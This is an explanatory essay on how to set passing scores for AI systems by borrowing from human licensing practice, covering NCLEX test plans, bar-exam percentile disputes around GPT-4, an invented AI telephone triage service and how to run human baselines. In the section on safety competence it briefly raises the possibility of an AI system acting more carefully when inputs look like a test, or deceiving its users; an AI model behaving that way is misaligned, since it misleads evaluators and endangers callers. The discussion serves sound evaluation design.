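# Setting passing scores for AI systems against human professional standards

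## What a passing score is and why an AI might need one

A passing score, also called a cut score, is the lowest test result that counts as a pass. Licensing boards, which decide who may work as a nurse, an architect or a lawyer, use passing scores to separate people who are competent enough to practise from people who are not. The structured procedure for choosing a passing score is called standard setting, and testing specialists have spent decades working out how to do it and how to defend the result. AI systems have begun to do work that used to require a licence, so someone also has to decide how well these systems must perform.

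### What a licence is for

*Assessment for Licensing and Certification* (Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl, 2025) traces the earliest records of governments regulating trades to around 2000 BCE, when authorities levied tariffs on people who practised medicine. The European guilds of the 1200s to 1400s wrote their own rules of entry, mainly to control their trades. The justification for licensing today is that an incompetent practitioner can do lasting harm and the client usually cannot tell in advance who is incompetent. By 2015 more than 1,100 occupations in the United States required a licence, and roughly 30% of American workers held one.

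The guild motive has not disappeared, and critics still accuse licensing boards of shutting qualified people out. Margolis and colleagues describe a case in which Utah's cosmetology board ordered a woman to stop offering African hair braiding without a licence. She sued, and the court found that the board's interest in protecting the public did not extend to braiding. In principle, then, licensing requirements should cover all the work that could endanger the public and no other work.

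This purpose also limits what a licence shows. Michael Kane, then director of research at the National Conference of Bar Examiners, wrote in The Bar Examiner's *The Role of Licensure Tests* that licensure neither guarantees excellent service nor ranks candidates by the service they are likely to give. CLEAR's *Licensure Examinations*, a guide for licensing boards, likewise says that the sole purpose of the examination is to identify people with the minimum knowledge and experience to do the job safely. Picking the best applicant is left to the employer. Bar examiners, for example, only need to keep out candidates whose ignorance would lose a client the case, even if a law firm wants the strongest of forty.

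### Why the examination does not stand alone

A person who wants a licence must typically complete a recognised education and a period of supervised practice, and pass one or more examinations. Most boards also check character and fitness. Many licence holders must then maintain their licence through continuing education or retesting, and the board can take it away. According to Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute, a state medical board can respond to a complaint by fining the doctor, ordering retraining, or suspending or revoking the licence.

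These parts make up for one another's weaknesses. Teachers watch a student for years and can set a project that takes months, but schools differ in what they demand and have tuition income to protect. Supervisors see a trainee do real work, but some are harsher than others, most come to like or dislike the trainee, and few will let the trainee handle dangerous cases. The examination and its scoring rules are the same for everybody, but it is short. The NCLEX, the licensing examination for nurses in the United States, has 85 to 150 questions and lasts at most five hours.

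Boards use standardised tests because judging people fairly by watching them work would take more time and money than boards have. Kane recounts that the National Board of Medical Examiners spent three years on a bedside evaluation of medical students with real patients. When two observers each rated the same student in a different situation, they agreed no more often than chance would predict. People's performance varies a great deal from task to task, so a fair judgement needs many tasks. Boards therefore test the skills that matter most and rely on the other requirements for the rest.

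The examination is meant to be only one part of the decision. Kane calls the skills it measures necessary but not sufficient, since a lawyer who does not know contract law puts clients at risk, but one who does may still be a poor negotiator. The *2026 NCLEX Examination Candidate Bulletin* (2026), from NCSBN, the council of nursing regulators that owns the test, describes the result as "an important component" of a regulator's decision.

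Some evidence does link examinations to how doctors perform in practice, though. Margolis and colleagues cite research in which doctors with board certification in internal medicine, a voluntary credential beyond the licence, were five times less likely to face disciplinary action than doctors without it. In another study, heart attack patients whose doctor was certified had 19% lower mortality. These are correlations, and certified doctors may differ from others in ways besides knowledge. The studies look at certification rather than licences because people who fail a licensing examination never get to practise, so their performance can't be compared with that of licensed doctors.

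Every doctor in those studies had already finished medical school and years of supervised training, so the figures measure only what an examination adds to that preparation. An AI system has no such history. Unless someone builds substitutes for the schooling and supervised training, its score has to provide evidence of competence that no human candidate's score has ever had to provide alone.

### Two ways to read the same score

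A passing score is the point on a test's scale that matches a performance standard, which describes in words the least that counts as adequate. To find that point, judges usually picture a minimally competent practitioner, someone just good enough to practise safely, and work out how that person would do on the test. According to the California Department of Consumer Affairs' *Criterion-Referenced Passing Scores* (1996), the judges should first agree on the work behaviours that distinguish this person from both a highly effective practitioner and an ineffective one. The panel should always include some newly licensed people, because they know what the start of a career looks like.

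A standard of this kind is criterion-referenced, meaning the board judges each candidate against a fixed level of competence, however many people reach it. The alternative is norm-referenced scoring, which ranks a candidate within a comparison group (testing specialists say "norm group"). Houck (2022), in *Criterion-Referenced Scoring Compares Performance to a Standard*, gives examples of both. College entrance tests show how an applicant did relative to other applicants. A driving test establishes whether a person knows enough to drive safely, regardless of how other test takers do.

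The two kinds of passing score can be far apart. In an invented example, ten people take a 100-question test and score 66, 68, 71, 73, 74, 76, 79, 82, 85 and 91. One board has a criterion-referenced passing score of 65, so it passes all ten. Another board passes the top seven, which puts its passing score at 73, so the candidate with 68 fails.

A month later, ten weaker candidates take the same test and score 44, 47, 51, 53, 56, 58, 60, 62, 64 and 68. A score of 68 reflects as much knowledge as it did a month earlier, but it is now the highest in the group. The first board passes only that candidate. The second board again passes seven, so its passing score drops to 53 and someone with that score can now treat patients.

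This is why licensing boards prefer criterion-referenced standards. In December 2022, NCSBN voted to keep its passing standards unchanged for the redesigned NCLEX that arrived the following April (NCSBN, 2022). Among first-time, US-educated candidates for registered nurse, the pass rate rose from 79.9% in 2022 to 88.6% in 2023, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *What's new to NCLEX?*. The rate could not have risen if the board had passed a fixed share of candidates, though it is hard to tell from these two figures whether the candidates had improved or the new format suited them better.

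Many tests have a pass mark of 70% because it sounds respectable, not because it marks a particular level of competence. The California department points out that some versions of an examination are harder than others, so a fixed 70% requires more competence on some versions than on others. A properly derived passing score is lower when the questions are harder. In practice, candidates' results also play a small part, since judges often look at how many real candidates would fail before they settle on a number, to check whether their picture of the minimally competent practitioner is realistic.

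The distinction matters for AI because many claims about AI systems are norm-referenced without appearing to be. For example, "The system did better than 80% of nurses" gives the system's rank in a comparison group, not whether it met a standard. That group's measured performance on the same test is called a human baseline. If the nurses were the second roomful of candidates above, beating most of them would be poor evidence that the system is safe.

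### Two ways to be wrong

Any test contains only a sample of the questions that could have been asked, so a candidate's score depends partly on which ones were chosen. Suppose the passing score is 65. A candidate who would average 62 over every possible question may get lucky, score 68 and pass. Passing a candidate who is not competent is an unsafe pass, or a false positive in statistical terms. A candidate who would average 67 may score 63 and fail, which is a needless failure, or a false negative.

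Raising the passing score makes unsafe passes rarer and needless failures more common, and lowering it does the reverse. A longer or better test can reduce both errors, but no test eliminates them. Margolis and colleagues add that the board knows some people near the passing score were misclassified but never finds out which ones.

Passing an unsafe candidate harms clients, while failing a competent one harms both the candidate, who loses a livelihood, and the public, which has one fewer practitioner. If a competent AI system fails, no career is at stake, and the developer's lost money is a different sort of claim from a person's lost livelihood. But the public is still harmed, because people have to wait longer for competent help.

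### What safety competence means for an AI

Safety competence, for an AI, is the ability to do a role's tasks without causing harm that a competent practitioner would avoid. Suppose an AI answers a health line and sends each caller to emergency care, a same-day appointment or self-care at home. Two versions each choose correctly on 95 of 100 test calls. The first version wrongly sent five people with ordinary colds to same-day appointments, while the second told five people with signs of a heart attack to rest at home. Only the first version is a plausible candidate for the job, even though both have the same score.

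Kane uses the same idea to explain what belongs in a licensing test. He quotes a 1979 call for heavier testing of problems that are "uncommon but harmful if missed". Routine record-keeping takes up much of a working day but deserves few questions.

The last part of the definition counts only harm that a competent practitioner would avoid, so the standard does not require perfection. Some callers will get worse after sensible advice because nobody could have detected the problem over the telephone, and that harm does not count against the service. But if a man who takes blood thinners calls after bumping his head, he is more likely to bleed inside the skull. If the service recommends self-care without checking whether he takes them, any resulting harm counts, because a competent nurse would have checked.

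General ability is different from competence at a particular job. A model may write software and answer medical examination questions better than most graduates and still not check whether a caller takes blood thinners, because that skill lies in knowing what to find out from a frightened person who volunteers the wrong details. Conversely, a narrow system that can only sort callers might do so very safely. Kane similarly warns human boards not to assume that more mastery of the tested skills always makes someone a better practitioner once they exceed the level that entry to practice requires. A very high score is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

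Safety competence is also different from good intent. A kind and honest nurse can still send home a patient who is having a heart attack. Human licensing assesses the two separately, with a separate check for felonies, serious lies and similar conduct. That check screens out people with a bad record but isn't meant to predict who will behave well. For an AI, the corresponding worries are whether it deceives its users and whether it behaves the same way outside the test as in it, and a count of correct decisions doesn't settle either. Inconsistent behavior would also undermine the competence score, because if a system is more careful whenever its inputs look like a test, its score is poor evidence of how it will perform elsewhere.

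### Why the question is live in 2026

*Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that Utah had become the first US state to let an AI chatbot renew prescriptions without a doctor. The state's medical board wants the pilot halted. Others want such systems licensed. Eric Bressman and co-authors proposed in November 2025 that clinical AI should pass what Penn LDI's summary calls "AI national board examinations". A board examination needs a passing score. The obvious candidate, "as good as a human", has no definite meaning until someone specifies which humans, which tasks, and how well those humans performed them.

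### The decisions, in order

CLEAR advises boards that a passing score is most defensible if they set it before anyone takes the examination. This matters even more for AI, because a developer who sees the results first can nearly always find some group of people that the system beat. Whoever sets the score should therefore make these decisions before the test, in this order, because the earlier decisions constrain the later ones.

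1. Define the role and the harms the test must cover. For the telephone service, this means which callers it takes, what it may decide alone, and what happens to a caller it sends to the wrong place.
2. Choose the comparison group. Nurses on the same health line, family doctors and emergency physicians would give three different baselines.
3. Choose the level: a novice, a minimally competent practitioner or an expert.
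4. Derive the passing score, either from judges' estimates for each test item or from performances they have observed, and settle who has the authority to adopt it.
5. Weigh unsafe passes against needless failures, and list the critical errors, the single mistakes grave enough to fail a candidate whatever the total score.
6. Decide how many test cases are enough to keep luck from carrying an unsafe system over the line.
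7. Check that the score means the same for an AI as it does for a person.
8. Specify what a pass permits, under whose supervision, and what will trigger a new test.

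## Defining the role and the harms the test must cover

A board can't decide how well a candidate must do a job until it has written down what the job is. Boards do this with a practice analysis, a survey of what practitioners do, how often they do it, and how much harm follows from mistakes. The board uses the results to write a test plan, which sets the share of questions for each kind of work. Testing an AI requires the same groundwork and more, because a human candidate comes with a legal scope of practice, a supervisor and a good deal of common sense that boards don't think to test.

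### From a nurse's working day to a test plan

NCSBN repeats its practice analysis for registered nurses every three years. For the *2024 RN Practice Analysis* (2025), it assembled ten nurses who were newly licensed or worked with nurses in their first year, and asked each to collect activity logs from at least four new nurses. The ten used these logs, job descriptions, performance evaluations and their own knowledge to write a list of 149 activities. They checked that new nurses do each one and that it was relevant to safe care.

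NCSBN then emailed a survey to 23,747 people, chosen at random from those who had recently passed the NCLEX. It divided the activities among six versions of the survey so nobody had to rate more than 25. After discarding replies from people who didn't qualify, such as those working fewer than 20 hours a week, it had 3,897 to analyse, or 16.5% of the people it reached. A response rate that low could skew the results, so NCSBN also surveyed some of the people who had not replied, and they rated the activities much as the original respondents had.

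The respondents had worked as nurses for 6.6 months on average, so they described the job as a beginner does it. For each activity, they reported how many times they had done it on their last working day, from 0 to "5 times or more". They rated its importance for client safety from 1 to 5, and its relevance to clinical judgement from 1 to 4. Frequency and importance often differed. Using approved terminology in records averaged 4.67 for frequency and 4.35 for importance, while emergency care procedures averaged 2.29 and 4.55. A test plan based only on frequency would give terminology twice as many questions as emergencies. The true gap in frequency is probably wider, since a nurse who writes forty notes a day gives the same answer as one who writes five.

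The importance ratings also have a weakness. The new nurses gave even the lowest-rated activity an average of 3.35 out of 5, perhaps because few people call part of their own job unimportant. The panel of ten rated the same list independently and thought most activities were less important than the nurses did.

Tillman, chair of NCSBN's examination committee, describes the next steps in *2026 NCLEX-RN and 2026 NCLEX-PN Test Plans*. The committee drafts a plan from the survey data, the judgement of expert panellists and comments from nursing regulators. The draft goes back to the regulators, then to NCSBN's board of directors, and then to a vote of delegates from the member boards. The percentages are therefore a decision informed by the ratings. They took effect on April 1, 2026, together with a passing score that a separate panel of judges helped set.

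| Kind of work | Share of new nurses' time, 2024 | Share of questions, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Management of care | 15.1% | 15–21% |
| Safety and infection prevention and control | 12.2% | 10–16% |
| Health promotion and maintenance | 11.4% | 6–12% |
| Psychosocial integrity | 11.2% | 6–12% |
| Basic care and comfort | 12.3% | 6–12% |
| Medication and intravenous therapies | 12.1% | 13–19% |
| Reduction of risk potential | 11.8% | 9–15% |
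| Physiological adaptation (managing acute, chronic and life-threatening illness) | 14.0% | 11–17% |

New nurses spend about as much time on basic care as on medication, but the exam has nearly twice as many questions on medication, probably because of the harm a medication error can do. Preparing and giving medicines had the highest average importance of all 149 activities, at 4.91.

Tillman (2025), in *2025 NCSBN Annual Meeting*, told delegates that the percentages would stay the same as in 2023. The list of activities beneath them did change. Becker's Hospital Review highlighted one addition, looking after internal monitoring devices such as pressure sensors inside the skull. Nurses had rated that task 1.43 for frequency and 4.26 for importance, so a task can be included in the plan even if most nurses rarely do it.

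### Writing down an AI's role

An AI built for one narrow role needs a practice analysis of that role. The NCLEX alone would not be enough for an AI that answers a health line. In the survey behind the NCLEX test plan, 81.9% of the nurses who responded worked in hospitals, so the plan mostly describes work on wards. Someone who answers a health line never inserts a catheter and can't see the patient. A practice analysis for this role would mean surveying telephone triage nurses and studying recordings of real calls.

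It also needs a written role description. State law sets what a nurse may do, and Tillman mentions that regulators check NCLEX questions against their own nursing practice acts. For an AI, somebody has to write the equivalent, which should cover the scope of the work, the level of autonomy, the cases that go to a human, and the conditions of use. The invented telephone triage service shows what each involves.

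The system handles calls in English from adults about their own new symptoms. It asks questions and then makes one of three decisions: emergency care now, a same-day appointment, or self-care at home. It doesn't diagnose, prescribe or change anyone's medicines.

The AI has high autonomy because it gives the caller its decision directly, without a nurse approving it first. If a nurse approved decisions first, the test would have to measure the nurse and the AI together, since a tired nurse may approve a bad suggestion that a good nurse might catch.

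The service must hand a call to a nurse if the caller is under 18, is pregnant, is calling on behalf of someone else or mentions self-harm. It must do the same if it can't understand what the caller is saying, or still can't choose between the three decisions after asking its questions. The test should include these calls even though they are outside the service's scope, because a child can still phone a service meant for adults. The test should also count unnecessary handovers, because otherwise a service could pass by handing over every call.

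The conditions of use are that a nurse is on duty to take such calls within a minute, and that the software is the version that was tested. A pass under these conditions doesn't cover running the service overnight without a nurse.

Of every 1,000 calls within the scope, 50 are true emergencies, 350 need a same-day appointment, and 600 need only self-care. For every 1,000 calls within the scope, the line also gets about 40 outside it that should go to a nurse.

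### Ranking harms by severity

In a test made of randomly chosen calls, 5% would be these emergencies, so a service that missed every emergency and got everything else right would score 95%. The role description therefore needs to be accompanied by a hazard list of the ways the service could hurt someone, with a severity rating for each.

In the list below, 5 means death or permanent injury, 4 means serious harm that needs hospital treatment, 3 means a longer or worse illness, 2 means cost and worry without injury, and 1 means a nuisance. Each rating describes the worst outcome that is reasonably likely, because every hazard would get a 5 if the panel rated the worst outcome imaginable.

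| Hazard | Severity | Calls in which it could happen |
|---|---|---|
| The service tells someone with an emergency to stay at home | 5 | 50 per 1,000 |
| It gives someone with an emergency a same-day appointment | 4 | 50 per 1,000 |
| It decides a call that it should have handed to a nurse | 4 | about 40 on top of every 1,000 |
| It tells someone who needs a same-day appointment to stay at home | 3 | 350 per 1,000 |
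| It sends someone to emergency care who doesn't need it | 2 | 950 per 1,000 |

Sorting the list by frequency would almost reverse its order. Triage nurses and emergency doctors should agree on the ratings before anyone sees how the AI performs, and the developer should not have a vote.

It is harder to settle how much weight severity should get. In *Validating the Test Plan Specifications*, O'Neill, Peabody and colleagues (2019) drew up seven test plans for the certification examination for American family doctors. They used a national survey to find how often family doctors met each diagnosis, and a panel rated how critical it was to diagnose and treat each one correctly. The plans ranged from frequency alone to criticality alone. Disorders of the nervous system got 4.5% of the questions when only frequency counted and 8.9% when only criticality did, compared with 3% in the actual examination.

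Criticality ratings didn't increase the share of every dangerous category. The share for heart and circulation fell from 17.6% to 8.5%, probably in large part because the method adds up the ratings of all the separate diagnoses in a category. A category with many diagnoses therefore gets a large share even if some of them are rare or mild. A hazard list can go wrong in the same way if someone splits one harm into six entries and then counts entries. O'Neill and colleagues concluded that data can show whether a set of proportions is reasonable but can't determine the right one, because that depends on what the test is meant to measure.

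Another way to make a rare harm count is to change the scoring. *An empirical evaluation of using domain critical errors in a performance assessment* (2017) cites a scenario-based part of the US medical licensing examination in which critical errors carry extra weight and negative points. This can't replace extra questions, because a penalty only affects the score if the system makes the error during the test, and it may not do so if the test includes only two or three emergencies.

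A good average score can hide weakness in a particular skill. In an early test of AI as a general practitioner, *Evaluating Clinical Competencies of Large Language Models with a General Practice Benchmark*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) listed and weighted fourteen skills, including recognising acute conditions, deciding when to refer and taking a medical history. They tested ten models, all since overtaken by newer ones. DeepSeek-R1 had the best overall score on written cases, but reviewers found fault with its assessment of acute and critical conditions in 4 of the 18 cases where that skill mattered, more than for any other model. Eighteen cases are too few to establish that it was the worst of the ten at this, but the problem was not apparent from its overall score.

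### Skills that nobody tests in a person

A practice analysis misses the work people do without noticing. A nurse wouldn't write in an activity log that she realised a caller was eight years old. Even if she did, the board wouldn't write a question about it, because every candidate would get it right and the question wouldn't help the board distinguish between them.

An AI may not be able to tell that a caller is a child. If the service turns speech into text first, the AI receives only the child's words, and the only clue may be a remark that Mum is at work. The test therefore needs calls from children who don't give their age.

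The nurses' list does include admitting ignorance. One of its 149 activities is to "recognize limitations of self and others and utilize resources", and every nurse who rated it said it applied to her workplace. But it is hard to test in an exam, because a candidate who would have fetched a colleague must still pick an answer. A new nurse who bluffs is likely to be found out later, during early training on the job. NCSBN found that 53.8% of new nurses worked with an assigned preceptor, an experienced colleague who guides them, for an average of 10.2 weeks. Another 33.6% did a formal internship or residency, for an average of 13.4 weeks. The AI service talks to callers alone from its first day, so its test must include calls where the right decision is unclear and the correct response is to hand the call over.

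Boards also assume that a candidate will behave consistently. People vary, particularly at the end of a night shift, but few nurses would change their advice because a caller said "tummy" instead of "stomach". An AI system can respond differently after a small change in wording, and many systems can give different answers to identical wording. A single correct decision is therefore weaker evidence about such a system than about a nurse, so the test has to repeat some of its calls.

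No list of these skills will be complete, because the people writing it have the skills themselves and tend to overlook them. Experienced triage nurses can help fill the gaps by listening to trial calls before the test plan is final and noting everything the AI does that surprises them, so that each surprise can be considered for the plan.

### The test plan for the triage service

| Kind of call | Share of test calls |
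|---|---|
| Emergency with plain signs, such as crushing chest pain | 15% |
| Emergency that comes to light only if the service asks the right question | 25% |
| Caller who needs a same-day appointment | 25% |
| Caller who needs only self-care | 20% |
| Call that the service should hand to a nurse | 15% |

Emergencies make up 40% of the test calls, eight times their share of the real calls within the scope. Most are hidden emergencies, like the man on blood thinners who has bumped his head, because a careless questioner misses those. The test includes self-care calls to detect a service that avoids missing emergencies by sending everyone to hospital.

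Trained actors make the calls and volunteer only what a real caller would. A written case summary would be unsuitable because it already contains the facts that the service is supposed to find out. When Li and colleagues had models question a simulated patient, none scored above 60, and the best did worse than doctors with less than five years' experience. When the patient had abdominal pain, that model did not properly explore how bad the pain was or whether it spread.

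The actors also repeat one call in five on another day, in different words. These repeats only show whether the decision changes and don't count towards the percentages.

Because the plan contains so many emergencies, the total score does not predict how often the service will be right on the real line. If it gets 90% of emergencies and 98% of all other calls right, it scores 94.8% on the test. On 1,000 real calls within its scope, 50 of them emergencies, it would get 976 right, or 97.6%, but would fail five of the people with an emergency. Both totals look high despite these errors, so whoever judges the test also needs the result for each kind of call.

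## Choosing which people to compare the AI with

The same score can place an AI near the top of one group of people and near the bottom of another. This difference can be large on licensing examinations, because very different groups take the same test and need the same score to pass.

### Four groups of nurses, one passing score

NCSBN's *2025 NCLEX Examination Statistics* (2026) breaks down the results for registered nurses by where candidates trained and whether they had taken the test before. The last column below follows from the pass rates, because an AI that only just passed would beat everyone who failed and nobody who passed.

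| Type of candidate, 2025 | Candidates | Passed | Share beaten by an AI that only just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-time, educated in the US | 192,916 | 86.7% | 13.3% |
| Repeat, educated in the US | 42,513 | 52.7% | 47.3% |
| First-time, educated abroad | 52,827 | 47.3% | 52.7% |
| Repeat, educated abroad | 40,187 | 30.5% | 69.5% |
| All candidates | 328,443 | 69.1% | 30.9% |

The AI's developer could truthfully announce that the AI had outscored more than two-thirds of a group of 40,000 nursing candidates, even though it had only matched the lowest-scoring candidate who passed.

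The statistics don't explain why the groups differ so much. Repeat candidates have all failed at least once, and people educated abroad may have trained for a different health system or be working in a second language. The gaps are stable. According to Kaplan's *NCLEX Pass Rates 2026* (2026), the pass rate in the first quarter of 2026 was 86.8% for first-time candidates educated in the US and 32.4% for repeat candidates educated abroad.

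Comparing the AI with all candidates doesn't solve the problem, because the mix of candidates changes with the season. From April to June 2025, just after American nursing students had graduated, two-thirds of candidates were educated in the US and taking the exam for the first time. From October to December, only 36% were. The overall pass rate fell from 73.7% to 57.6%, so an AI that just passed would have scored higher than 26% of candidates in spring and 42% in autumn.

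### GPT-4 and the bar examination

The best-known dispute over a comparison group began in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) put the model's score on a simulated Uniform Bar Exam at 298 out of 400, or about the 90th percentile of test takers. Many US states use this exam to license lawyers. Half the marks come from 200 multiple-choice questions and half from written work.

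Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, tried to find out where the percentile came from. The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), which writes the exam, publishes no percentiles, and OpenAI cited no source for this one. The researchers who ran the simulated exam mentioned only "a percentile chart from a recent exam administration". The most prominent charts online came from Illinois, and one from February 2019 places a score of 300 at the 90th percentile.

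Most people who take the bar exam in February are retaking it after failing in July. The median score in Illinois was about 264 in February and 282 in July. Martínez therefore compared GPT-4's score with three other groups.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written work |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th percentile | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
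| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The July figures come from another Illinois chart. No such chart exists for the last two groups, so Martínez estimated their scores. NCBE had published first-time takers' average on the multiple-choice half, 143.8, and it scales the written half to match, so he doubled that figure to estimate an average total of 287.6. He assumed that the scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and calculated its spread from New York's pass mark and pass rate. The standard deviation is (pass mark − average) ÷ z, where z is the point on a standard bell curve below which the share of people equals the exam's failure rate.

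The result implies a standard deviation of about 35 points. GPT-4's 298 is 10.4 points above the average, or roughly 0.3 standard deviations, and about 62% of a bell curve lies below that point. To compare GPT-4 with people who passed, Martínez removed everyone below 270, the most common pass mark. That takes away the bottom 31% of first-timers. Of the remaining 69%, GPT-4 beat 62 − 31 = 31, and 31 ÷ 69 is 45%. (His abstract says 48%, which is what his table gives for a score of 300.)

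These estimates also have weaknesses. The percentiles for each half assume that anyone who scored below 135 on that half failed the whole exam, which Martínez admits is implausible. The written score is doubtful whichever group GPT-4 is compared with, because the graders were lawyers without training as bar graders, and they compared its essays with sample good answers instead of using the official scoring guides. VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the original researchers reject Martínez's conclusion. The multiple-choice score is more reliable, because Martínez reran that half and GPT-4 got 75.6% of the questions right, compared with 75.7% in the original test.

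A score of 298 can therefore be at both the 90th percentile and the 45th, depending on the comparison group. The 45th is more relevant to the claim that GPT-4 performs like a lawyer, because people who fail the bar don't become lawyers. GPT-4 passed whichever group it is compared with, because 298 is above a passing score of 270.

Retakers still pull down the February results. A test can measure minimum competence even if more than half the people taking it fail, provided most of them have already failed once. Sean Silverman, a bar exam tutor quoted in ABA Journal's *Repeat test takers drag down bar pass rates for February exam* (2026), doubts that a test with such a high failure rate can do so. The July group changes too. NCBE (2026) reported that the average multiple-choice score fell from 142.4 in July 2025 to 140.7 in July 2026, so an AI with the same score would now beat slightly more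 people than it did a year ago. Ten jurisdictions had switched to a new exam in the meantime, which may account for some of the fall.

### How models do on such examinations now

GPT-4's results are out of date. Descrybe, a company that sells a legal AI system, gave 200 multistate bar questions to ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They got 88.5% to 93.5% right, according to Descrybe's *AI built for law outperforms ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on legal reasoning* (2026). Newer models have since replaced all three.

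Essay questions separate the models more. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) covers eight models and 42 students who answered essay questions from the Thai bar examination, where the pass mark is 15 out of 30. Two models scored 20, one scored 16 and the rest scored between 8 and 12. Fifteen students (35.7%) passed. The paper reports that two models (25%) passed, but by the scores it lists, three did (37.5%). With so few models, one borderline result decides whether AI appears better or worse than the students. The paper also notes that the same data could be reported as showing that models are level with the median student or that they pass less often than people do.

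Models have also done well against law professors, a much more demanding comparison group. *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds* (Toohey, 2026) reports that sixteen professors wrote answers to 40 questions about contract law, then graded answers without knowing which came from a colleague and which from an AI. They preferred the AI's answer in 75% of nearly 3,000 comparisons. They also flagged AI answers as misleading or harmful far less often, according to Scottish Legal News' *Invitation to cheat*. This is strong evidence about answering contract-law questions in writing, but weaker evidence about advising a client, who may leave out the fact on which the case depends.

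### Whose work should set the baseline?

People seeking a licence are the easiest group to use, because boards already have thousands of their results on a standard test. But the group includes people whom the board will turn away, and an AI that beats them has shown only that it is better than some people who aren't allowed to do the job. First-time candidates who went on to pass are a better choice, though they have barely started work.

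The case for comparing the AI with licence holders is stronger. The public already relies on them, so an AI that does as well arguably adds no risk that society hasn't accepted. But a licence usually covers a whole profession, and its holders may be out of practice at any particular part of it. In February 2026, California's bar exam for lawyers already licensed elsewhere had a pass rate of only 57.0%, compared with 84.1% a year earlier, according to the State Bar of California's *State Bar announces February 2026 bar exam results* (2026). Many who failed are probably good at the law they practise. Likewise, a nurse who has spent ten years in an operating theatre may be no better than a new graduate at questioning a frightened caller.

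That points to people who do the task every day, which for the telephone triage service means nurses who answer health lines. They are harder to recruit than nurses in general, but their results are more informative about the job. They also have habits, good and bad. If a line is so short of staff that its nurses rush every call, an AI could match them and still tell people having heart attacks to stay home. A human baseline therefore can't replace a fixed standard of safety.

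Another approach is to ask who would help the user if the AI did not, which is sometimes nobody. Suppose a rural health line closes at midnight, and anyone who needs it after that would search the web or wait until morning. An AI that is worse than a triage nurse might still leave them better off, and it seems perverse to withhold it because it falls short of a nurse they can't reach.

This argument has force, but it is easy to abuse. People with nobody to ask still act. A man with chest pain may call an ambulance, and a service that tells him to rest at home instead has made things worse. Test calls can't measure how often that would happen, because they don't include people deciding for themselves. The alternative can also change once the AI is in use. A health authority with a cheap service that runs all night has less reason to hire a nurse, and the absence of a nurse then justifies keeping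 the service. NCSBN doesn't lower the NCLEX passing score for places that are short of nurses. The lack of an alternative is a better reason to run a limited trial and compare its results with what happened before than to lower the passing score.

Finally, people rarely work alone from memory. A triage nurse usually has software that prompts her with questions for each symptom, and she can ask a doctor about a difficult case. Anyone deciding whether to replace her with an AI needs to know how well she does with that support. If the AI will instead advise a nurse who makes the decision, the right comparison is between nurses who have the AI and nurses who don't.

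The choice of comparison group could decide whether the triage service passes. Suppose again that the service gets 90% of emergencies right, and so misses five emergencies in every 1,000 calls. The baselines below are invented.

| Comparison group | Emergencies recognised | Emergencies missed per 1,000 calls |
|---|---|---|
| Callers deciding for themselves | 70% | 15 |
| Newly licensed nurses without telephone experience | 84% | 8 |
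| Triage nurses working alone from memory | 90% | 5 |
| Triage nurses with their usual software and a doctor to consult | 96% | 2 |

The service looks like a great improvement in the top row, but it misses more than twice as many emergencies as the nurses in the bottom row. The bottom row is the right baseline here, because the health line would otherwise employ those nurses with those tools. Choosing that baseline doesn't settle whether the service must match the average nurse in that group, the weakest acceptable one or the best. If a law required performance at a "human benchmark" without specifying which humans, the developer could choose any of the four rows.

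### Measuring the baseline properly

Published human baselines are often too vague to show how the chosen group was tested. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 reports on benchmarks for AI systems that handle images and text. Only 49 had a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit for the people who took the test.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a report should disclose. The standard is for tests of whether AI could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, but its questions about human baselines apply to any role. Much of the reasoning behind those questions comes from Wei and colleagues (2025), who recommended how to run and report human baselines.

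McCaslin and colleagues warn that a badly run test of people produces a baseline that is too low, which may make an AI seem more dangerous than it is. In a licensing test, the same mistake makes the AI seem safer than it is. A developer who wants a licence has a reason to leave the mistake uncorrected, so somebody else should run the baseline test.

**Sampling and qualifications.** McCaslin and colleagues ask testers to report the number of participants, their qualifications and the recruitment method, including anything likely to bias the sample. Calling participants "experts" isn't enough, because their expertise may have little to do with the task. For the triage service, the testers could draw names at random from the staff lists of several health lines, including night shifts. They should report how many nurses declined, since those who agree to a test may be more confident. If several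 groups matter, the testers should keep their results separate, as *AwarenessBench* (2026) did for high-school students, PhD students and IT engineers.

**Number of people.** *AwarenessBench* had 12 people in each group, which is few if they vary much. The typical error in a group's average is the standard deviation of individual scores divided by the square root of the number of people. If triage nurses' scores have a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, the average is typically off by 3.6 points with 5 nurses, 1.8 with 20 and 0.9 with 80. Testing the same 5 nurses on more calls would give a more precise estimate for those nurses but not for the profession. McCaslin and colleagues report that Wei and colleagues recommend calculating the number of people in advance from the size of difference the test needs to detect.

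**Pay and effort.** Developers work hard to get the best out of a model, and the people it is compared with need a reason to try too. When Martínez gave GPT-4 a detailed prompt with worked examples instead of a bare question, its multiple-choice rank among people who had passed the bar rose from the 48th percentile to the 82nd. For human participants, a sample disclosure in the STREAM standard describes specialists who earn $200 an hour plus a bonus for high scores. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), 424 online workers received £15 an hour. The triage nurses should get at least their normal wage. A large bonus might make them more careful than they are on an ordinary shift, although any test will do that to some extent.

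**Time and references.** McCaslin and colleagues want reports to state how long people had, how long they took and what they could consult. Otherwise, "human baseline" can describe very different conditions. Participants in *AwarenessBench* could use a calculator and a dictionary but no search engine or chatbot. The online workers could use the internet and AI tools, provided they didn't rely on AI alone, so their results partly measure AI. Triage nurses should have the same references and tools they have at work. If their usual software contains an AI, the testers should say so.

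The AI and the people it is compared with should be tested on the same items and scored the same way. Testers often shorten the human version of a test to save money, and Wei and colleagues warn that this may make the results less comparable with the AI's. No nurse can take every test call, so each should get a random selection with the same proportions of each kind of call. The same actors should call the nurses and the AI, and the graders should see only the decisions, without knowing who made them.

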